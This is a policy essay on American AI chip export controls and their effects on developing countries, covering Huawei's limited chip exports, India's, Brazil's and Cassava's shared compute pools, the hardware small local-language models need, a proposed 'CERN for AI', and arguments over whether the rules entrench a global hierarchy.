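Very few developing countries can get Huawei's AI chips. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He said it supplied limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

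Malaysia has come closest to a large government order for Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that it would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said at the time that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. By September 2026 the government was again seriously considering them, for a RM2 billion (US$494 million) project to give Malaysia more control over its data. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* notes that choosing them would be the first known case of a foreign government officially picking Chinese AI chips over American ones.

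Huawei is also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and American officials have been preparing a rival bid. In June 2026, Huawei was only considering installing Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It already sells cloud services there, so it could rent out the chips instead of selling them. Customers would then depend on Huawei for both the chips and the data centre.

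Huawei's chips perform less well than Nvidia's. The 950DT can carry out 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chinese engineers who spoke to Graylin put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading ones. Linking thousands of Huawei's chips makes up some of the gap, but this works better for training models than for cheap everyday use. Chinese developers still train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei chips in 2027.

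Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% because components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. A foreign buyer would also need skilled engineers to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

Using Chinese chips also carries a risk under American law. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used certain Huawei Ascend chips, including the 910C that Malaysia is considering, might violate US export regulations. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software or had them made with American equipment, in which case the foreign direct product rule could apply. A Malaysian ministry could therefore face American penalties even if it used the chips only within Malaysia.

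The November 2026 rule makes choosing a supplier harder for Malaysia. Waiting for American licences makes a Chinese supplier more attractive. But BIS considers how well a government cooperates when reviewing licence applications, so a Huawei order might hurt Malaysian companies that still want Nvidia chips.

### Whose chips are in the public pools?

India has the largest public scheme of the three, although the government does not own most of the chips. The government approved the scheme, called the IndiaAI Mission, in 2024. Private companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks provide the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of approved users' bills. By the end of 2025, companies had committed more than 38,000 chips. In February 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would add another 20,000. These totals count what suppliers have agreed to provide, so fewer chips may be in use.

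The average subsidised price in India for an hour on one chip is about 65 rupees, or roughly 70 US cents, compared with about $12 for an H100 at Amazon's original rate. The comparison makes the Indian scheme look better than it is, since Amazon's rate was high and the Indian pool includes some cheaper chips. But 100 hours on one chip would cost an Indian student about $70, which a university department could afford.

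Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, is one of the scheme's biggest users. The government chose it in 2025 to build a model for Indian languages and allocated it 4,096 H100s for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch.

India's pool still depends on American suppliers. Most of its chips come from Nvidia, and others from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. The scheme gives the Indian government more say over who gets computing power within India, but BIS could still require licences for new chips, as it now does for Brazil.

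Brazil's AI plan promised R$23 billion of spending from 2024 to 2028, part of it for the government supercomputer that may now have to wait for American approval. Researchers already have a smaller machine, Santos Dumont, in Petrópolis. The state-controlled oil company Petrobras paid for an expansion that added a few hundred Nvidia and AMD chips. Scientists apply for time by proposing a project, so those who can't afford to rent chips can still use the machine. A few hundred chips are enough for many research projects, but not for running a chatbot for the whole country.

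Africa's best-known project belongs to a private company, Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025 it announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. It planned to have 12,000 within three to four years, after adding data centres in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, at a cost of up to $720 million. Even if Cassava installs all 12,000, that would be less than a third of the number already committed in India, which has slightly fewer people than Africa.

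Cassava sells computing power to companies, governments and researchers, and has to recover its costs from them. American chip rules would still affect those customers when they use its data centres. Exports of advanced chips to Egypt, for example, already need a licence.

### What can a modest computer run?

A computer must hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but users can round the numbers to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes, so:

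memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 is free to download, but few organisations can afford to run it themselves. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia B300 chip has 279 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six of them. Companies usually sell these chips in servers of eight, and the spare memory holds the text of users' conversations. The eight chips alone would cost about $280,000, and a Brazilian or Malaysian buyer would need an American licence.

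The table applies the same formula to three smaller models built for languages of the Global South. The last column shows the minimum hardware that could hold each model.

| Model | Languages | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM (South Africa) | Five African languages, including Swahili and Hausa | 0.4 billion | 0.2 GB | A phone |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | Southeast Asian languages | 32 billion | 16 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
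| Sarvam 105B (India) | Indian languages | 105 billion | 53 GB | One H100 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | General use | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Six B300s |

A good laptop can run the Singaporean model without an internet connection, a subscription or an export licence. A health worker could use it to translate advice or summarise a long document without sending patient records to an outside server. Its developers reported that, on their own test of Southeast Asian languages, it beat all other open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters.

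Speed is the next limit, because the computer has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. A typical new laptop can read about 100 gigabytes a second, so it can run a 16-gigabyte model at about six tokens a second, roughly as fast as one person reads. An Nvidia H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, enough for 300 tokens, and can work on many users' requests during each pass. A hospital with hundreds of staff would therefore do better with one shared server than with hundreds of laptops.

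Adapting an existing model is also possible on modest equipment. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington adapted a 65-billion-parameter model on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory by training only a small set of additional parameters. A university with one such chip could train an existing model on the vocabulary of local farming or law.

Training a model from scratch is much harder. The usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 gigabytes, the memory of about seven H100s, before it processes any text. Training also takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would occupy 1,000 H100s for nearly seven months at 40% of their peak speed.

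This is why many local-language projects begin with someone else's model. AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, used models from Meta and Google before building this version on Alibaba's Qwen. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, started from Meta's Llama. Its developers had spent only about $550,000 by the launch. They depended on Meta's decision to publish Llama, though they can keep using the version they adapted.

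InkubaLM, a small model, is useful for limited tasks such as judging whether a Swahili comment is positive, but it cannot replace a general chatbot. Models that fit on a laptop store fewer facts than large ones and make more mistakes on long, complicated tasks, such as finding a bug in a large program. Many languages also have too little written material for training, which better chips cannot fix. People have to record speakers, digitise books and check the results.

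### Would a "CERN for AI" help?

Two civil society networks want developing countries to share computing power on a much larger scale. In July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum, which has 45 member organisations, and the Global South Alliance, which has 26, proposed a "CERN for AI", according to CADE Project's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a joint statement*. A central hub would coordinate research centres in different countries, and researchers from developing countries could use the centres' computing power.

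The name comes from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay according to their national income. They share a particle accelerator that no single university could afford. AI researchers have a similar problem, but sharing is easier for them in one respect because they can use distant chips over the internet.

The chips for a facility with 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, at $30,000 each. If researchers kept them busy 70% of the time, they would provide about 61 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 600,000 projects of 100 GPU-hours each. Students and small companies in many countries could adapt models to their languages and test foreign models for dangerous mistakes.

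The same facility would be much less useful for training large models. A single training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy all 10,000 chips for about a month, and other researchers would have to wait. Members would need to decide whether to build one large model or support thousands of small projects. The networks chose a distributed system, which favours the small projects because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

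Nobody has yet agreed to pay for the facility, and its founders would have to choose whose chips to buy. Nvidia's would be faster and easier to use, but a centre in São Paulo or Jakarta would need an American licence for them. Huawei's are scarce and could expose users to American penalties.

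## Do the rules entrench a global hierarchy?

Critics of the American chip rules often say that they lock poorer countries into a low place in the world economy. The full argument has five parts:

1. Countries that can build and run advanced AI will become richer and more powerful than those that cannot.
2. The United States grants access to the necessary chips according to a country's political alignment or the nationality of the buyer's owners.
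3. The countries affected had no part in making the rules.
4. Early leads grow, because chips attract engineers and investors, who bring in money for more chips.
5. The rules therefore make today's ranking of countries permanent.

The case that the rules entrench a global hierarchy combines arguments from economic history, political science, postcolonial thought and international law. No single writer makes the whole case, and some of the writers were discussing other rules or wrote before the chip controls existed.

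### Kicking away the ladder

The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang popularised the idea that rich countries obstruct countries that develop later. In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang (2002) argues that rich countries press poor ones to open their markets and protect patents, although they themselves grew rich by doing the opposite. Britain protected its industries heavily from 1721 until about 1860, and the United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907. The book's title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, who accused Britain of kicking away the ladder it had climbed.

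Chang was writing about tariffs, subsidies and patents, so the idea applies to chips only by analogy. The chip controls do not stop Malaysia from subsidising its own industry. Nobody in Washington tells Malaysians that they would be better off without chips, so the charge of hypocrisy mostly does not apply. But latecomers face an obstacle that the leaders never faced. American companies built their first large models with as many chips as they could afford, while a Malaysian company now also needs permission to buy them.

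A closer parallel is Britain's eighteenth-century bans on exporting textile machinery and recruiting skilled workers for factories abroad. The machinery ban lasted until the 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, emigrated anyway in 1789 and helped set up the first successful water-powered cotton mill in the United States. The bans did not hold back American industry for long, but Slater could memorize the design of a spinning machine, and an advanced chip factory is too complex for anyone to memorize.

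### Power over the hubs of a network

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how one government can acquire this kind of power. They argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs that everyone has to use. These hubs usually emerge for commercial reasons, without government planning. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

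The November 2026 rule gives BIS both powers, through licences and the monthly reports it collects. Farrell and Newman's theory shows how Washington can use these powers, but not that their use holds back poor countries. They also expect states to look for ways round a hub once someone has used it against them, so this kind of power may weaken with use.

### Coloniality and exclusion

Decolonial theory studies what remains of colonial rule after independence. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac apply it to AI. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their main concept is coloniality, the survival of colonial patterns of power in politics, the economy and ideas about whose knowledge counts. They distinguish metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which have less power and contest the metropole's authority. They suggest that today's technology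 companies are metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

A data centre in Johor that runs American chips for foreign tenants fits this description fairly well. But the American rules do not follow colonial history closely. The top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule included South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, while Switzerland was in the middle tier with Kenya. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that careless use of the theory can reduce the world to "North and South" or the powerful and the oppressed.

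Okolo and Raji describe how early leads in AI might grow. Leading AI companies attract the best researchers, which helps them raise money and extend their lead. The companies' home countries also gain influence over technical standards and ethical principles, which they then use to strengthen their position. Okolo and Raji call the resulting dependence a form of technological colonialism.

Many of the causes Okolo and Raji identify have little to do with export law. An estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Many of the universities with the best-known AI degrees are in the United States and Britain and teach in English. The cycle also does not always protect the leaders. By Okolo and Raji's figures, China holds about 70% of the world's AI patents and the United States 14%. Patent counts are a crude measure,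 but China has advanced a long way since 1980, when it was poorer per person than Kenya. However, it had a huge home market and a government that could spend on a scale few latecomers can match.

### The legal complaint

In *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay, the Indian law student Shivam Kumar objects that one state has ranked all the others by their access to essential infrastructure, and that no international rule limits how it does so. The countries concerned have no right to an explanation and no appeal. Kumar leaves open whether the controls are good policy. The essay was written in June 2026 about the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, which BIS never enforced. The objection applies more directly to the November rule, which is in force.

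Kumar argues that the ranking undermines the sovereign equality of states, which is in the UN Charter, and the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. Neither principle obliges a country to sell anything. The 1986 declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. That same year, the International Court of Justice ruled in Nicaragua v. United States that a state may stop trading with another unless it has agreed otherwise.

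Countries can challenge chip export controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), although Völkerrechtsblog's essay suggests that they have nowhere to complain. WTO rules generally forbid restrictions on exports other than taxes, with an exception for national security. The United States says that only the government using this exception can judge whether it applies, but a WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Brazil or Malaysia could therefore bring a case, but would probably gain little from it. The 2019 ruling still left governments a great deal of discretion, and no panel has applied the rules to AI chips. If the United States lost, it could stall the dispute by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

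### The case for controls

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it is concerned that Chinese and other restricted companies could use American chips to develop AI for military and intelligence work. BIS lists better conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a program that finds weaknesses in a power grid, and China's government encourages civilian companies to share technology with its armed forces. An exporter therefore cannot rely on what a Chinese customer says it will do with the chips.

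Chinese AI labs do gain access to advanced chips through third countries. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended the rule in an interview for the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He said that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand that contained Nvidia's GB300 chips. He thought closing this route would have a major effect on China's AI industry if BIS enforced the rule. He also said it would be awkward for Beijing to complain of serious harm while insisting that its companies do not depend on foreign computing power.

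Limits on dangerous technology can protect poor countries too. A government with few cybersecurity specialists would struggle against an attacker using advanced AI. India, the Philippines and Vietnam have territorial disputes with China, so they have reason to welcome slower progress in Chinese military AI, whatever they think of American licensing. Mohamed and colleagues observe that conflict zones in developing countries are the first to face AI's risks to peace and security. They meant this as a criticism of early AI principles that ignored those places, but it is also a reason to control some systems.

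Belfield, who proposes a non-proliferation agreement for AI chips, argues that inspections would also help trade by giving suppliers the assurance they need to keep selling. If the United States had no way to check who used American chips in Malaysia, it might refuse to let anyone sell them there, as it usually does with China. The United Arab Emirates got better access after accepting American safeguards. Belfield adds that the controls cover a tiny part of the market. He and his colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls do not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

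Belfield nevertheless counts hierarchy among the drawbacks of his proposal. Like the nuclear treaty, it would separate countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not, and he accepts that critics could call this unfair and arrogant. He expected that Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it. He answers that the American controls already exist and both parties in Washington support them, whereas his agreement would offer countries a way to qualify. That is a good reason to prefer his proposal to the present rules, but it does not justify those rules.

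### How the critics answer

Some critics doubt that limiting computing power prevents much military use. Gupta and Reddie cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training models to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Such a specialised model needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot. The controls therefore fail to restrict some weapons, though a system that can plan complicated cyberattacks may need many more chips.

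Commentators also disagree about how much Chinese companies need the restricted chips. Gupta and Reddie point out that DeepSeek and Tencent trained strong models on chips that complied with American rules at the time. But Fedasiuk cites a former OpenAI researcher who found that nearly every leading Chinese model had used the most advanced computing power, even where the rules were meant to prevent it. Both may be partly right, because newer models such as Kimi K3 are much larger than DeepSeek's R1.

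American policy is hard to reconcile with a strict view of the danger of exporting AI chips. BIS has approved large sales of them to China, yet a Brazilian university now needs a licence for a single server. The chips approved for China were older than Nvidia's newest, and the university may still get its licence, but it could fairly ask what risk its server adds.

The servers in Thailand also give some reason to doubt that the controls protect everyone. Kimi K3 is free to download. If the rule stops Moonshot from training later models abroad, it may slow Chinese military research, but it may also leave developing countries with fewer free models.

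### Do America's friends get the chips?

Political alignment explains the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule better than it explains the current rule. According to an essay on Völkerrechtsblog, the three tiers closely matched countries' relations with the United States. The 18 partners in the top tier were all close to the United States, but Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier.

The November list fits the pattern less well. The United States has designated Brazil and Thailand as major non-NATO allies, and Singapore signed a new American-led declaration on AI supply chains the day before BIS announced the rule. Buyers in India, which is not an American ally, and in most African countries generally need no licence. BIS's stated reason was the risk of diversion, but even Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier". He said he did not follow the Brazilian market closely, but thought its weaker rules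 on disclosing who runs a company might explain the concern.

Alignment matters more once a country is on the list, because BIS considers how well its government cooperates. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who sums up the American message to buyers of the best chips as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". This overstates the present rule, because a data centre can still provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP and can apply to provide more. Poling may be right about the direction of the rules, which he expects to become harder to comply with until companies have to choose a side.

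China also applies pressure. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies that followed American restrictions on Huawei chips could be breaking Chinese law. Okun and Viterale note that China had earlier retaliated against South Korea for hosting American missile defences and against Australia for questioning the origins of COVID-19. A Malaysian company may be unable to obey one power without offending the other. Weaker American influence over the chip supply would not necessarily give smaller countries more freedom.

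### Does the exemption for American owners fit a security aim?

The exemption for buyers with American headquarters is the best evidence that the rule favours one nationality, because these buyers do not have to show that they check their customers better than a Brazilian or Japanese competitor does.

It has a plausible security reason. American authorities can demand documents from a parent company in Seattle and prosecute its managers, which is much harder in Jakarta. The largest American cloud companies also have a lot to lose. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States itself, but the big American providers are unlikely to risk serving them. American companies abroad still have to observe the limit on serving Chinese customers.

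But BIS has strong powers over foreign companies too. It can cut them off from American technology by putting them on the Entity List. It can also vet individual companies of any nationality in advance, as it did when it approved the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 in July 2026. A French company that accepted the same inspections as Microsoft would seem to pose no greater risk in São Paulo.

The best defence of the exemption may be that it saves work for BIS, which is short of staff and can sort buyers by headquarters more quickly than it can inspect each one. That would justify a temporary exemption better than a permanent one. It also does not explain why BIS told G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" or apply again by April 2027. If they were safe enough to approve as Emirati companies, their safety should not depend on changing nationality.

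The exemption is likely to help American companies. Analysts quoted by The Business Times expect demand for Malaysian data centres to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links, though this effect has not yet been measured. Malaysia's government has objected on this point in particular. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

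### Would the gap exist without the rules?

Most of the global hierarchy would exist without the controls, because the compute divide was already wide before most of them and has many other causes. Some writers blame the controls as well. In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) report on an early 2025 workshop in Europe where experts from universities, industry and government discussed the chip industry. They conclude that export controls and the cost of entry together exclude smaller economies from shaping AI. The workshop collected expert opinion and did not measure how much each cause contributes.

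The controls on China helped create Malaysia's data-centre industry, which might be smaller now if there had been no American controls at all. But the image of the ladder still fits, because Washington's November rule restricted the industry while Malaysia was still using it to develop.

The rule also makes it harder to own chips than to rent them. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, told CNA that it would hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips. Customers of American cloud providers would be less affected. Gupta and Reddie similarly say that limits on computing power in general push poorer countries into depending on software and infrastructure from the Global North.

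Many countries could become richer by renting chips, but a government that rents all its chips has less to bargain with. The claim that chips decide a country's rank is therefore more convincing when rank means political power than when it means income.

### Do early leads last?

Some advantages grow with time. Engineers learn to run large clusters through practice, and lenders prefer companies that have already repaid a loan. A six-month delay can therefore set back a new company more than an established one. Hendrichs expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and says lenders wait if a company cannot tell them when its chips will arrive.

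Hardware leads fade much faster. Belfield notes that chips become outdated too quickly to be worth stockpiling. A country that starts in 2030 will not need the chips of 2026, and it will be able to use whatever models and methods others have published by then. But it will need a steady supply of new chips, which gives a supplier lasting influence even if each lead is temporary.

"Entrench" is too strong a word, because the rules have not been stable enough to fix a permanent order. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of publishing it, and the UAE moved from a suspect group to a favoured one in July 2026. Völkerrechtsblog's essay also stresses how quickly the rules change. Companies outside the United States still suffer from the uncertainty, because they have to make ten-year investments under rules that may last only a year. The rules make other countries' plans depend on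 decisions in Washington, which can raise a country's position as well as lower it.

### Intention, effect and justice

People who call the rules hierarchical may mean that the United States intends to keep developing countries down, that the rules have this effect, or that it is unjust to impose the rules on countries that had no say in them. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

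There is little evidence that Washington wants Brazil or Malaysia to stay poor, and more that it wants American companies to lead. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) interprets the October 2023 rule as mainly an effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, though BIS cited national security. American officials often equate national security with staying ahead in AI. But the United States can stay ahead of China without holding back Brazil, and a government can foresee that its policy will hurt others without intending that harm.

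American officials never defined exactly which military uses of AI they wanted to prevent. Gupta and Reddie argue that this lack of a clear standard could let a policy that began with security drift towards industrial advantage, even if nobody planned it. They note that when the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not discuss whether the rule reduced the danger from weapons. BIS later counted Emirati investment in the United States as a reason for easier access to chips, which fits their account.

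The claim about effects is partly true. The November rule puts local companies in the five countries at a disadvantage to American-owned ones, and it makes it harder to serve Chinese customers everywhere. But it did not create the wider gap between rich and poor countries, and most of the poorest countries have so far felt little direct effect.

The claim about injustice does not depend on the other two. A court that convicts someone without a hearing treats them unjustly, even if the judge means well and reaches the right verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a related argument in *Republicanism* (1997), that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. A Brazilian company whose licence arrives in a week has lost little money, but its plans still depend on the goodwill of a government that does not answer to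 it.

The facts support the complaint that the countries had no say. American officials wrote the November rule, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the comment period that followed does not delay compliance. The Commerce Secretary can also add a country without consulting its government.

Foreign governments have some bargaining power, and the UAE used it to negotiate better terms. But a right to be heard would matter most to countries without money or military help to offer.

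Defenders of the controls can reply that countries have no right to a say in what others sell. On this view, Brazil has no more right to chips that an American company makes in the United States than to American fighter jets. This argument is weaker for AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict trade between other countries, and buyers have almost no other suppliers. The more completely one state controls a supply that others need, the more its decisions resemble governing them rather than choosing what to sell.

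Defenders make a better argument on security, which is that a government cannot wait for everyone's consent before it closes a smuggling route, because a long public consultation would give smugglers time to move their stock. Giving every country a veto could also let one country block all action, as Russia has often done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. These are good reasons to act quickly, but they don't justify refusing to explain or review the decision afterwards.

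The complaint also applies outside the Global South. Switzerland, Poland and South Korea had no vote on the American rules either. Even American companies have limited rights, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. But Indonesia has fewer ways to influence the rules than American companies, which can lobby their own government, or South Korea, which makes memory chips that the United States needs.

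In Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar asks for published reasons for treating countries differently, a role for those countries in setting the criteria, and some form of review. Kumar admits that this would still sort countries into groups, and that technologically powerful states would have the most influence over the criteria. As a precedent, Kumar cites the replacement of CoCom by Wassenaar, which has more members and publishes its lists. Kumar claims only that shared control is better than none.

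BIS could do part of this without a treaty. It could publish its evidence against each of the five countries without revealing intelligence sources, say what a country must do to get off the list, and set a deadline for deciding licence applications. Malaysia would still have no vote and BIS could still refuse a licence, but the Malaysian government would know which accusations to answer and which laws to change.
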